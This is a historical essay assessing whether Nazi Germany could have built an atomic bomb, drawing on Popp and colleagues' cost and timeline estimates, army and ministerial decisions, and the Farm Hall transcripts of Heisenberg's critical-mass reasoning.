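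Popp and colleagues misread the figure of 60,000 when they treat it as the V-2's workforce and as an upper limit for a German bomb project. Only 5,000 to 6,000 prisoners assembled rockets, alongside 2,000 to 3,000 German civilians, and a similar number of prisoners did construction work at the site. Most of the rest were digging new underground factories, mainly for aircraft.

The regime could certainly find labourers. Neufeld puts the number of foreign workers in Germany in 1944 at seven million, nearly all of them forced labourers. It would have had much more trouble finding skilled people for plants unlike any that existed. Popp and colleagues assume that prisoners would have worked on the reactor, the chemical plant and the waste stores without proper protection. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had also suspected this. Such work could have killed a great many prisoners.

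The V-2 is less useful as a technical comparison. The army had been developing rockets since the early 1930s, and a test rocket flew successfully in October 1942, before mass production began. Engineers could also fix many faults by trial and error. Popp and colleagues write that when rockets kept exploding as they re-entered the atmosphere, the engineers packed glass wool around the warhead, and about 70 percent then reached the ground before detonating. Nobody could have worked that way with only enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The V-2 shows that the regime would spend heavily on an unproven weapon once the basic device worked, but the uranium project had no comparable working device.

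### Why enrichment was out of reach

Popp and colleagues (2026) use the costs and dates of the Manhattan Project to estimate what a German bomb would have required. They first rule out a uranium bomb because of what the Americans had to build at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

One Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, separated uranium with magnets in huge vacuum tanks. Its builders borrowed more than 12,000 American tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnet coils. The tanks alone needed 4,800 operators. Another plant, K-25, pumped uranium gas through 2,892 tanks containing metal membranes with millions of tiny holes. The membranes were so hard to make that the first gas entered the plant only in January 1945. By mid-August 1945 the whole complex had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb.

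Oak Ridge cost one and a half times as much as the V-2 programme at the exchange rate Popp and colleagues use, 2.5 marks to the dollar. That would have been a great burden for Germany, but perhaps not an impossible one. They say Oak Ridge cost three times as much, which is true only at the older rate of five marks to the dollar.

Y-12 used 1.85 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity between November 1943 and September 1945, at a cost of nearly 8 million dollars. At 2.5 marks to the dollar, that was twice the budget of the entire German project. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using close to 1 percent of American electricity, or up to 2.7 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Germany generated about 85 billion kilowatt-hours in 1943, so a full copy of Oak Ridge would have taken roughly 3 percent of its supply.

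Time is the stronger objection. Construction of Y-12 began in February 1943, thirty months before Oak Ridge had produced enough uranium for its first bomb. To produce as much by June 1944 at the same pace, Germany would have had to start building in December 1941, when Harteck and Groth were only beginning to study the centrifuge. Germany had no process to build a factory around, and a plant of that size would also have been an easy target for bombers.

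### A plutonium bomb by 1944?

Plutonium was cheaper, and a plutonium bomb needed only about a tenth as much material as the American uranium bomb. Popp and colleagues think a few such bombs were just conceivable if Germany had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940.

To affect the war, Germany would have needed several bombs before the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. German physicists learned about element 94 in the summer of 1940, which left about four years. The Americans took six years. Scientists and companies did the groundwork from mid-1939 to mid-1942, and the Manhattan Project then took three more years to make its first four bombs.

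Popp and colleagues believe that a well-funded programme could have done the groundwork much faster, since Frisch and Peierls wrote their memorandum in a few days. If the groundwork had taken one year instead of three, a start in mid-1940 would have led to bombs in mid-1944. That timeline is generous, because the memorandum was only one part of the groundwork. The rest included testing dozens of piles and making the first plutonium in a cyclotron, and Germany had no suitable cyclotron at home.

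The next step is to ask how large a reactor Germany would have needed. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about 0.75 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power. At 100 megawatts, that gives

0.75 × 100 = 75 grams a day

6,000 / 75 = 80 days

for 6 kilograms, about the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. The three Hanford reactors together needed only about 11 days for a similar amount.

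Producing the plutonium for three German bombs would have taken 240 days at full reactor power. To finish by the end of June 1944, the reactor would have had to reach full power by early November 1943. That schedule leaves no time for cooling the fuel, extracting the plutonium or building the bombs. The American pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, X-10, started up that same November and never exceeded 4 megawatts in the period that Popp and colleagues describe. Germany would have had to run a reactor 25 times as powerful before the Americans had tested theirs.

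Such a reactor would have needed far more uranium metal than Germany made. At Hanford, operators left the fuel in the reactor for only about 100 days. In that time, a 250-megawatt reactor made some 19 kilograms of plutonium in 255 tons of uranium, or about 74 grams per ton. At that concentration, making the 6 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb would have required about 80 tons of metal, nearly six times Germany's wartime production.

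A German reactor could have got more plutonium from less uranium by leaving the uranium in for longer. But more of the plutonium would have captured a further neutron and turned into plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can set off a bomb too early. Cooling would also have been much harder, because producing 100 megawatts in 13.7 tonnes of metal means more than 7 megawatts per tonne, compared with about 1 at Hanford.

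Heavy water was just as scarce. Chicago Pile-3 used about 6,300 kilograms of it and ran at 0.3 megawatts, a power at which it would take 73 years to produce 6 kilograms of plutonium. Even at its best wartime rate, 180 kilograms a month, the Norwegian plant would have needed 35 months to fill that small pile. The programme would have had to order heavy-water plants in Germany in 1940 or 1941, before anyone there had shown that a pile could multiply neutrons.

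The irradiated uranium would then have gone to a chemical plant. Because it is full of intensely radioactive fission products, the Americans separated the plutonium by remote control behind thick concrete walls, filtered the exhaust gases and stored the liquid waste in underground tanks. Popp and colleagues point out that a bomb hitting such a plant in Germany would have caused a regional catastrophe, and conclude that both the reactor and the chemical plant would probably have had to be built underground.

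Germany's record of underground construction suggests that it would probably have struggled to build uranium plants underground. The V-2 factory opened within months, but it took over existing tunnels. Neufeld writes that crews finished none of the new underground factories begun near Nordhausen, and virtually none elsewhere in Germany and Austria.

Finally, plutonium metal was difficult to work with. Solid plutonium takes six forms as it heats up, and the Americans had to alloy it with gallium to keep its shape. Because of plutonium-240, they also had to surround the core with explosives that squeezed it inwards, and the detonators had to fire within about a microsecond of one another. Germany had one advantage here, because its army had already done advanced work on shaped charges, which focus the force of an explosion. But nobody connected that work with plutonium.

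Popp and colleagues conclude that a German plutonium bomb was "not totally impossible but very unlikely". The shortage of metal suggests that even this is too optimistic, unless the refining industry had expanded as early and as fast as everything else.

### The more hopeful estimate of 2023

Three years earlier, Popp and de Klerk had been more optimistic, writing that a plutonium bomb was economically possible and that the first bombs would have cost around 20 million dollars each, or 100 million marks at five marks to the dollar. They based this on the budget of Los Alamos and an investment of 600 million dollars at Hanford, which could then supply 36 bombs a year.

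The figure is much too low. It seems to come from dividing the cost of the works by a year's output, but the first bomb requires a complete reactor, a complete chemical plant and a laboratory to design the weapon. Los Alamos alone cost 74 million dollars. The 2026 paper gives no new price for a German bomb, but we can make a rough estimate from its figures. If cost fell in proportion to the reactor's power, a 100-megawatt version of Hanford, which cost 390 million dollars, would have cost about 52 million. Adding Los Alamos brings the total to 126 million dollars, or about 315 million marks at the newer rate. This is probably a minimum, because small plants usually cost more for their size. A full copy of both sites would have cost about 1.2 billion marks, still well below the cost of the V-2.

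So the older paper's price was wrong, but its conclusion that Germany could have found the money holds up. Its timetable is more doubtful. Popp and de Klerk thought that smaller plants and up to two extra years might have produced a few bombs before the war ended. They cited the physicist Eugene Wigner's wartime warning that the Germans might build a 100-megawatt reactor and have six bombs by the end of 1942. At one bomb every 80 days, that reactor would have had to be running at full power by early September 1941, when no German pile had yet shown a net gain of neutrons.

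## Who decided to keep the project small, and on what information?

Germany would have had to decide on a large programme in about 1940 to have a plutonium bomb before the end of the war. Nobody proposed one that year, as far as the surviving papers show. The Army Ordnance Office left the project at its original size, then gave it up in the winter of 1941–42 because it would not help the war effort soon enough. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, could have reversed that in June 1942, but the physicists gave him no plan to approve.

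### Half a page on explosives

In June 1939 Siegfried Flügge, a theorist at Hahn's institute, published the first widely read German article on nuclear explosions. He wrongly predicted that a chain reaction in natural uranium, which cannot explode, could match a volcanic eruption. Karl Becker, the general who headed Army Ordnance, discussed the article with Esau and the physicist Max Planck, and a newspaper printed a simplified version in August. Popp and de Klerk find it surprising that no Nazi leader took any notice.

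In December 1939, Heisenberg reported to the army that enriching uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives "several powers of ten" stronger than any existing ones, and that the uranium-235 had to be almost pure. Paul Otto Müller, a young theorist in Berlin, confirmed that it needed to be this pure. But Popp and colleagues note that Heisenberg gave the explosive only half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and described it vaguely, as a reactor that explodes. *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (Meyer and Schwarz, 2015) is about this omission. In the second part of the report, in February 1940, Heisenberg was more doubtful about carbon but wrote that otherwise not much had changed.

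An officer who read both parts would have learned that a bomb was possible in principle but required a material nobody could make in more than microgram amounts. He would not have learned how much of it a bomb needed, how long the work would take or what it would cost.

Becker's successor, Emil Leeb, recorded after the war that his office had not expected a bomb in time "with the available research resources". The office was right about a uranium bomb, but its forecast did not cover what Germany could do with more resources.

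### A new head of Army Ordnance

General Becker had trained as a chemist, held a professorship at the Technical University of Berlin and presided over the Reich Research Council. When he took the uranium work away from Esau in 1939, he moved it from one organisation he headed to another.

In early 1940 the armed forces' High Command accused Becker's office of failing to supply enough ammunition, and in April he killed himself. Leeb suggested in his 1947 memoirs that the High Command had caused the shortage itself through contradictory orders and had made Becker a scapegoat.

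Leeb was a career soldier with no ties to science. He gave the research department 13 lines in his memoirs and left the uranium project out of his list of the office's wartime achievements. He worried most about interference from the Nazi party and the High Command. Erich Schumann ran the research department under him. Schumann had moved quickly in early 1939, when he told his staff to collect everything published on fission and to prepare a nuclear section, but he later dismissed the project. Diebner, who ran the project from day to day, held the lowest rank open to a civil servant with a degree.

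There is little evidence that Becker's death was a turning point, although it replaced a scientist with a soldier just before the most important news of the project arrived. Popp and colleagues say that nobody will ever know what Becker intended, and Popp and de Klerk note that his biography does not mention the project. Becker himself had set it up as a small academic study.

### The summer of 1940

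Within about four months of Becker's death, the physicists knew that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. This should have reopened the question, because the army thought a bomb was out of reach due to the difficulty of separating uranium isotopes, and plutonium did not require separating them. Plutonium had its own difficulties, starting with the need for a working reactor, but nobody had assessed them. There is no sign that Leeb or Schumann asked for a new assessment. The office's internal papers on the project are lost, so they may have discussed it, but no work followed.

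The timing helps to explain this, because Germany had just defeated France in six weeks and there seemed to be no harm in waiting. Popp and colleagues write that a bomb seemed unnecessary, and that nobody thought about the power it might give Germany after the war was won.

The scientists did not press for a larger project either. Popp and de Klerk found no requests for more money, staff, materials or equipment in the scientists' secret reports. Leeb therefore had no proposal to turn down, and the project could stay small without a decision from him.

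### Nine months to produce results

By December 1941 the German army was in trouble outside Moscow, and Hitler had ordered faster arms production. Schumann called a meeting early that month to discuss what this meant for research.

Accounts of the new rule differ. According to Popp and de Klerk, the office had to concentrate on work that would give results within nine months. Park and colleagues quote a looser wording, which required only that an application be certain "in the foreseeable future". Popp and colleagues describe an order to stop research that would not produce results in time for use in the war.

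A nine-month limit would have ruled out almost everything in the project, because it would have expired in September 1942, three months before even the Americans had a critical pile. Under the looser versions of the limit, someone could still have argued for a bomb if the war turned out to be long, but they would have had to show how long the bomb would take.

Leeb readily accepted Schumann's proposal to hand the project back to the Reich Research Council. Until late 1941, a bomb had seemed unnecessary to the army because Germany expected to win soon. Now Germany needed weapons at once, and a project lasting four or five years seemed useless.

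### The army's report of February 1942

Before giving up control of the project, the army summarized it in a long report for a conference in Berlin at the end of February 1942. The report mentions element 94 only in its hopeful introduction and conclusion and in an appendix, which cites Weizsäcker's prediction but no experimental work.

The technical chapters are just as weak on how a bomb would work. They list two important ways for neutrons to cause fission: slow neutrons splitting uranium-235, and fast neutrons splitting uranium-238. They omit fast neutrons splitting uranium-235, which is the process in a uranium bomb. The report relies on the early work of Heisenberg and Müller for the explosive.

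The introduction gives one figure for a bomb: an explosion would require "presumably" about 10 to 100 kilograms of material. That range was reasonable. In November 1941 an American committee had estimated between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and the American government went ahead. But the German technical chapters contain no calculation to support the figure, so a reader could not have checked or improved it.

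The report also put off any work on an explosive until the project had a self-sustaining pile, and said that nobody could yet reliably judge the prospects of an explosive.

The report is hopeful at the beginning and end but has little substance in the middle. Popp and de Klerk think that Diebner probably wrote the introduction. His office was about to drop the project, and he was writing for people who would help decide its future, so he had good reason to stress what it might lead to. The technical chapters, however, could describe only work already done. Popp and de Klerk add that people under a dictatorship tend to describe their work in flattering terms.

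This explanation is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with Popp and de Klerk's larger theory that the army office wanted to keep politicians from taking an interest in a bomb. An office with that aim would be unlikely to advertise a powerful new explosive on the opening pages.

The report also came a little too early. Heisenberg and Döpel's Leipzig pile first showed a net gain of neutrons between March and May 1942, after the army had made its decision. Wirtz was later surprised that nobody had made the importance of that result known in Germany.

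### What Speer heard

The physicists now had to explain their work to civilians and politicians. On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg gave a non-technical lecture to senior research officials, in a series sponsored by the Education Ministry. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) prints the text, which shows that he understood the basics of how to obtain material for a bomb. The American Institute of Physics (1995) counts the lecture as one of three talks he gave to high officials during the war.

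The second briefing, on 4 June 1942, was to Speer and a group of military commanders. Speer had taken office in February and was looking for new weapons, and some of the commanders had become interested in an atomic bomb. This was the project's best chance of winning political support.

The physicists told Speer that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources they had, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall (6./7. August 1945)*. Three years from that meeting would have been the summer of 1945. That forecast was accurate for the Manhattan Project, which tested its first bomb in July 1945, but even five years was far too optimistic for about seventy German scientists with almost no industry behind them.

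Like Leeb's office, the physicists had based their answer on the resources they already had. Speer was one of the few people in Germany who could have changed those resources, so he needed to know how much faster the work could go with a hundred times the money, but nobody seems to have worked that out for him.

Speer wrote in his memoirs that the physicists asked for several hundred thousand marks, small amounts of scarce metals and some building work. Annoyed by such modest requests, he suggested one or two million marks, but they apparently could not use that much. Heisenberg also declined Speer's offer of large cyclotrons, which the Germans needed to study plutonium. By then the refusal probably made little difference, because Bothe's cyclotron in Heidelberg took six years to build.

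Heisenberg described the meeting in an interview with Ermenc, which Stadt Haigerloch has put online. He said that the physicists "hesitated very much to ask for too much money" because a large request would have caused too much excitement. He had told his colleagues something similar at Farm Hall in 1945, in a conversation that Walker quotes. He said then that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend employing 120,000 men. He also claimed that they had convinced the authorities that spring that the thing could be done, and that large funds had then become available for the first time, though Speer's account of the sums does not suggest that they were large.

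Erhard Milch, the air force general who had helped organise the meeting, remembered the presentation as unconvincing. Speer concluded that there would be no bomb during the war. The army had already given up the project, and a bomb begun in June 1942 could hardly have been ready in time. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* therefore gives the meeting too much weight when it treats Heisenberg's scepticism there as the reason the idea was dropped.

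### The danger of promising a bomb

Esau, who took charge again late in 1942, understood why a physicist might not want to convince a minister that a bomb was possible. According to Popp and de Klerk, he warned his colleagues that too much talk of a bomb could get them locked up for two years, and told them, "If two years later there is still no bomb, you are lost."

His warning implies that the scientists had much more to lose than to gain by promising a bomb. Members of the Uranium Club were exempt from military service and had better working conditions than in the previous twenty years, and they could keep both by promising little. Promising a bomb would bring them more money, but they would also have to answer for a deadline that nobody knew how to meet. Leeb had reason to be careful too, since Becker had killed himself after accusations that his office had failed to deliver.

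Scientists were safer giving a cautious forecast, whatever they privately thought about building a bomb for Hitler. The regime's leaders were therefore unlikely to hear the strongest case for a bomb from the people who knew most about it.

Fear of a rival also did not push anyone to act. Physics World reports that German scientists still believed at the end of the war that they were ahead of the Allies. A minister who shared that belief would have had little reason to pay for faster work.

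Esau and his successor Gerlach inherited a small reactor project and kept it small. There is no sign that either asked for a new estimate of what a bomb would need. Gerlach took over in January 1944, five months before the Allied landings in Normandy, when a new estimate could no longer have changed much.

### The British estimate

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote their memorandum in Birmingham in March 1940, about a month before Becker's death. Nobody had asked them to write it, and Popp and colleagues attribute it to scientific curiosity.

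The Frisch–Peierls memorandum estimated that a ball of pure uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons if it had a radius of 2.1 centimetres and a mass of about 600 grams. In a smaller ball, too many neutrons would escape. The true figures are about 8.5 centimetres and 50 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had assumed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 about eight times as readily as they really do, so they underestimated how far a neutron would travel before causing another fission. That made their radius about four times too small and, because mass grows with the cube of the radius, their mass more than sixty times too small.

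The Frisch-Peierls memorandum was also wrong about how to enrich the uranium. It proposed a plant with about 100,000 separation tubes of the kind Harteck was trying in Hamburg, which turned out to work very badly with uranium.

But the memorandum gave officials information they could use. It had two parts, a technical paper and a plain summary for people who were not physicists. It explained why the bomb needed fast neutrons and estimated that a five-kilogram bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. It also warned of the radiation and pointed out that Germany might be working on the same weapon.

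The British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to check the claims. The committee could now break one vague question into several that experiments could answer, such as how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235 and which enrichment process would work. It reported in July 1941. The table compares what it told British officials with what German officials had heard by the time of the Speer meeting.

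| Question | Germany, by June 1942 | Britain, by July 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| What material? | almost pure uranium-235, or element 94 | almost pure uranium-235 |
| How much? | "presumably" 10 to 100 kg, with no calculation | about 11 kg |
| How powerful? | several powers of ten above ordinary explosives | equal to 1,800 tons of TNT |
| What factory? | none proposed | an enrichment plant costing about 5 million pounds |
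| How soon? | not in less than three to five years | first bomb by the end of 1943 |

The British estimates were also badly wrong. The enrichment works at Oak Ridge cost sixty times the estimated five million pounds (about 20 million dollars). The Hiroshima bomb used about six times as much uranium as the committee had forecast and came more than a year and a half later than it had predicted. If British and American officials had known the true price in 1941, they might have been less willing to begin.

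### The slow American start

The United States had money, safe territory and many of the best physicists, yet it still took two years to commit itself. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, after receiving a letter signed by Albert Einstein, but the committee's first research grant was only $6,000.

In May 1941 an American committee under Arthur Compton was still describing bombs that worked with slow neutrons. Popp and colleagues call this a strange oversight, because American scientists had access to the MAUD meetings. The oversight also shows that the confusion in the German report of 1942 was not unique to Germany. Compton's committee turned to fast neutrons only in its second report, in July, when the physicist Ernest Lawrence raised the idea in connection with plutonium.

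The British findings then helped to change minds in Washington. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, presented them to Roosevelt, who approved a much larger effort to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. On 6 December the officials in charge announced an all-out effort. At about the same time in Berlin, Schumann was calling his meeting, and the German project was about to lose its main sponsor.

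The British estimate only partly explains the difference. The Americans had also made plutonium by then and shown that it splits readily, and they did not face Germany's shortages of coal, steel and soldiers. Britain had the estimate first but lacked the factories to act on it, so its officials concluded that the full-scale plant would have to be built in North America.

### Was it a reasonable decision?

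Walker thinks the army's choices made sense at the time. As Popp and colleagues summarise his account, a wonder weapon had little priority while Germany seemed to be winning, and when the war turned against Germany, the army had to concentrate on projects that would produce results quickly. He accepts that the state never attempted the huge industrial effort a bomb required.

Popp and colleagues put the failure earlier. They argue that nobody in Germany wrote anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum and nobody in authority ordered one, so the army had no basis for a decision either way. Still, they too call it reasonable that the army never seriously considered a weapons programme, given the cost and the small chance of success.

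The disagreement is mainly about 1940. Walker's case is strong for the winter of 1941–42, when a new bomb programme would almost certainly have come too late and would have taken resources from a failing war effort. It is much weaker for the summer of 1940, when the army had a new route to a bomb, plenty of capable theorists and no military emergency. Asking two or three of them to spend a few weeks on the problem would have used almost no resources, and the army could still have said no afterwards.

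It is harder to say what the answer would have been. A careful estimate might have confirmed that a bomb was out of reach. But if German theorists had made the same error as Frisch and Peierls and told Leeb that 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, the army might have started a large enrichment programme in 1940, built around separation tubes that did not work.

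## Did the German scientists hold back, or did they not understand the bomb?

Several German theorists had the skill to write an estimate like the one by Frisch and Peierls, but none did. Writers disagree about whether they chose not to or didn't know how. Both sides rely heavily on the captured scientists' conversations in August 1945, which British officers secretly recorded.

Those conversations show that Heisenberg knew a bomb needed fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235, but had never properly worked out how much it would need. He had decided early on that Germany could not build a bomb during the war, and he was glad. It is much harder to tell whether anyone left the calculation undone on purpose.

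### The competing accounts

The journalist Robert Jungk popularized the story of moral restraint in 1956 with *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, which described a secret plan by the German physicists to keep a bomb from Hitler. Thomas Powers went further in 1993, writing that Heisenberg had not simply let the project die but had "killed it."

Many readers took Jungk's book for Heisenberg and Weizsäcker's own version of events because he had interviewed them. But Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, reports that both men wrote Jungk long letters objecting to his exaggerations. In the Danish edition, Jungk printed only the praise from Heisenberg's letter and left out his remark that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler.

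In Gottstein's view, Heisenberg found that a bomb was possible in principle but would take too long to build, the government agreed, and Heisenberg happily accepted a small reactor project. This spared him from choosing between building a bomb for Hitler and risking his life by refusing. Gottstein worked at Heisenberg's institute for twenty years, so he is well informed but not neutral.

Goudsmit and the historian Paul Rose blamed incompetence and arrogance. Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg would certainly have built a bomb if he had been able to, and that Heisenberg believed throughout the war that a bomb would take tons of uranium-235.

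Walker accepts neither the heroic story nor the damning one. In his 2024 book, which Popp and colleagues quote, he writes that whether the Germans tried to build a bomb "depends on the meaning of 'try'". The state never made the industrial effort, but he thinks the scientists made as much progress as they could with what they had.

Popp and de Klerk argued in 2023 that Heisenberg and the army office steered away from any success, including a critical pile, that might interest politicians in a bomb. They were more cautious in a 2026 paper with Reed. On whether the physicists were keeping their distance from a brutal regime, the three wrote, "We will never know." But they still sharply rejected Walker's claim that the physicists worked as hard as they could.

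### What the microphones recorded

The British held the ten scientists at Farm Hall from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946. They recorded the conversations on discs, transcribed and translated the parts that seemed useful, and then reused the discs. Historians therefore have only selected passages in English, and some of the mistakes in them may be the translator's. Nobody outside the governments concerned could read these passages until the early 1990s.

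On the evening of 6 August the scientists heard on the BBC that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records Weizsäcker saying that they had not built one "because all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he didn't believe this but was thankful they had not succeeded. Later that night Bagge told Diebner that the claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them.

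Weizsäcker himself gave several explanations. The same evening, he said the German scientists had all been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war. He also said that with an earlier start they might have had one in the winter of 1944–45, and that even an American-sized effort would have failed because the Allies would have smashed the factories. He sounds like someone trying out explanations rather than someone who had followed a plan for years.

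His conduct early in the war also counts against him. In *Bomb Apologetics*, Bernstein and Cassidy ask why he volunteered his idea for a new explosive to the army in 1940 if he objected to a bomb on principle. According to the original British reports, which the American Institute of Physics has put online, Wirtz reminded the others that the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics had taken out a patent in 1941 for producing such a bomb.

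The patent came up while the ten scientists were drafting a joint statement to correct the newspapers. All of them signed it, although Heisenberg had to persuade five, including Weizsäcker. They wrote that Germany had no bomb because one had not seemed possible with the technical means available there, and they did not mention principles.

In a 1959 letter to the publisher Paul Rosbaud, von Laue, who had done no fission research, described how the moral explanation took shape. He called it the *Lesart*, or "version", and wrote that the scientists developed it in conversations over meals, with Weizsäcker leading and Heisenberg mostly silent. The *Lesart* was that they had not wanted a bomb, either at all or because they could not finish one in time. "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view," von Laue wrote.

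Von Laue's memory was not perfect. On 7 August 1945, Weizsäcker told him that history would record that the Germans made a working reactor while the Americans and British developed "this ghastly weapon of war". This was a moral comparison, although no German reactor had worked.

The scientists also disagreed about how the project had begun. Bagge recalled a meeting in September 1939 at which Bothe stood up and said, "Gentlemen, it must be done." Weizsäcker answered that half of those present had been against it, while Harteck said it was one third of those who understood the subject. There may have been real reluctance from the start, but it was not unanimous.

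Heisenberg's own account that evening was closest to Gottstein's. He described relief rather than a refusal to build a bomb. He said he had never thought they would make one, and "at the bottom of my heart I was really glad" that they were to build a reactor instead.

### Heisenberg's 54 centimetres

At first Heisenberg did not believe the Hiroshima bomb had anything to do with uranium. He doubted the Americans could have ten tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn asked why Heisenberg used to tell him that 50 kilograms would be needed and now said two tons, but Heisenberg would not commit himself.

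A fuller announcement at nine o'clock removed the doubt. Later, alone with Hahn, Heisenberg admitted that he had never worked out the amount because he "never believed one could get pure '235'". He tried to calculate it on the spot.

In pure uranium-235, he reasoned, each neutron splits a nucleus and releases two more, so the number doubles at every step. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴ neutrons. Splitting that many nuclei uses up about half a kilogram of uranium and releases as much energy as roughly 10,000 tons of TNT. Each neutron travels about 6 centimetres before it splits a nucleus, and each new one sets off in a random direction. After *N* steps of such a random walk, the typical distance from the start is the step length times √*N*:

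6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

Heisenberg concluded that the lump needed a radius of about 54 centimetres, "and that would be about a ton".

The last part of Heisenberg's calculation is wrong even on his own figures. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 0.66 cubic metres, and uranium weighs about 19 tonnes per cubic metre, so the lump would weigh 12.5 tonnes. Bernstein and Cassidy get 13 tons, three tons more than any bomber of the war could carry. The step length was also wrong. They give the true distance as about 17 centimetres, which by Heisenberg's method would give a lump of some 280 tonnes, whereas the real critical mass is about 50 kilograms.

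Heisenberg calculated how large a lump must be to hold the neutrons through all 80 doublings. The method fails because a chain reaction can lose many of its neutrons and still grow, as long as each fission causes more than one other on average. Suppose so many neutrons escape that each fission causes only 1.2 more. The reaction then needs about 300 steps instead of 80 to reach the same size. At about a hundred-millionth of a second per step, that takes only three millionths of a second, and nearly all the energy comes in the last 25 steps.

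The critical radius therefore depends on the balance between fission and escape in a single step, not on the number 80. Bernstein and Cassidy put it very roughly at one step length. They add that Heisenberg's 6 centimetres would then give a critical mass of 1 kilogram, but this is also a slip, since a uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 17 kilograms.

Heisenberg's other remarks from those two days suggest that he was improvising. Just before the calculation, he had guessed that the Americans might be separating 30 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. At that rate, producing the ton he then calculated for a bomb would have taken more than thirty years, but he did not comment on this. He also told Hahn that the ton would explode with about the force of 20,000 tons of ordinary explosive, which makes sense only if less than a thousandth of it split. The next day Hahn asked what share of the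 uranium splits, and Heisenberg said practically all of it. A whole ton would then equal nearly 20 million tons of TNT, so the two answers are compatible only if he had already abandoned the one-ton estimate.

He got several other things right that night. He knew that slow neutrons could not drive a bomb. He suggested surrounding the uranium with a reflector to send neutrons back, which he thought would cut the amount needed to a quarter. He guessed that the bomb had two halves, each too small to explode, which came together as it dropped.

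Harteck, a physical chemist, did better on the critical mass. In the early hours, in front of Weizsäcker, Wirtz and Bagge, he estimated a radius of 14 centimetres and a weight of 200 kilograms, which was within a factor of four of the correct mass. The formula as the British typed it would give only about half that radius, so the transcript is probably garbled. But Harteck used the step length and the number of neutrons per fission, and did not count generations.

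On 14 August Heisenberg gave the others a lecture with a quite different calculation. According to Meyer and Schwarz, he arrived at a critical radius of 6.2 centimetres. A sphere of that radius contains about 19 kilograms of uranium, which is too little for a bare critical mass but reasonable for one inside a reflector.

The table lists the figures that people have attributed to Heisenberg. Gottstein collected most of the earlier ones.

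| Date | Occasion | Amount of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| during the war | told Hahn, as Hahn recalled on 6 August 1945 | 50 kg |
| February 1942 | army report, author uncertain | 10 to 100 kg |
| about 1942 | told Ardenne, according to Ardenne's memoirs | a few kg |
| June 1942 | told Field Marshal Milch | the size of a pineapple |
| 6 August 1945, early evening | told the group at Farm Hall | 2 to 10 tons |
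| 6 August 1945, late evening | told Hahn | "about a ton" (12.5 tonnes by his own figures) |
| 14 August 1945 | lecture | about 19 kg |

These figures seriously weaken Rose's view that Heisenberg had always believed a bomb would need tons of uranium. Most of the low figures come from later memories, but Hahn mentioned 50 kilograms unprompted, to Heisenberg himself, within hours of the news of Hiroshima.

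Meyer and Schwarz also found a mistake in Rose's reading of Heisenberg's 1939 report. Rose thought that a ratio in it compared the neutrons escaping from a uranium sphere with those produced inside by fission. It actually compares them with the neutrons from an outside source. For a sphere of radius *R* inside a reflector, Heisenberg wrote

escaping neutrons / source neutrons = 1 / cos(*R*/*l*)

where *l*, the diffusion length, depends on the material. The ratio grows without limit as *R* approaches 1.57 × *l*, and that is the critical radius. Heisenberg had derived this for a reactor. With values for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, the same reasoning would have given him a rough critical mass for a bomb in 1939.

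Heisenberg had the means to calculate the critical mass, but that doesn't mean he did. Meyer and Schwarz suggest that he gave a figure of tons early in the evening to hide his knowledge, which he hoped to use in bargaining with the Allies, and that he later used the random walk to simplify the explanation for Hahn, a chemist. This is hard to believe. By the time he described the random walk, Heisenberg knew that the Americans had a bomb, so he had little left to bargain with, and a simplified explanation need not give an absurd answer. It is more natural to suppose, as Gottstein does, that Heisenberg had once made rough guesses but never calculated the value, and that he had forgotten the guesses by 1945.

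### What other physicists concluded, and Walker's reply

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, used the transcripts to argue in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate a critical mass in 1945 and so could not have been working on bombs. Heisenberg had wanted a reactor, and hoped it would impress the Allies if Germany lost. Gottstein reports second-hand that Bethe thought Heisenberg perhaps did not want to know the critical mass.

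Edward Teller, another Los Alamos physicist, admired Heisenberg's decency and could not imagine him willingly supporting the Nazis. Popp and de Klerk also count Teller among the experts who agree that the Germans did not know even the basic problems of building a bomb. Teller's good opinion of Heisenberg's character is compatible with a poor opinion of his bomb physics.

Bernstein and Cassidy were harsher, finding that the scientists had not backed away from the bomb on moral grounds. They thought the scientists had convinced themselves that a wartime bomb was not feasible, partly for sound economic reasons and partly because they overestimated some technical difficulties.

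Walker replied in 1995 that Heisenberg had suffered from a "temporary confusion". Some evidence supports this view, since Heisenberg apparently gave sensible figures in 1942 and recovered within eight days in 1945. But someone who had once done the calculation properly would hardly have started by counting eighty generations of fission, and Heisenberg told Hahn privately that he had never done it. His quick recovery shows his ability, although it helped greatly that he now knew, as he had not in 1940, that the bomb worked and that an aircraft could carry it.

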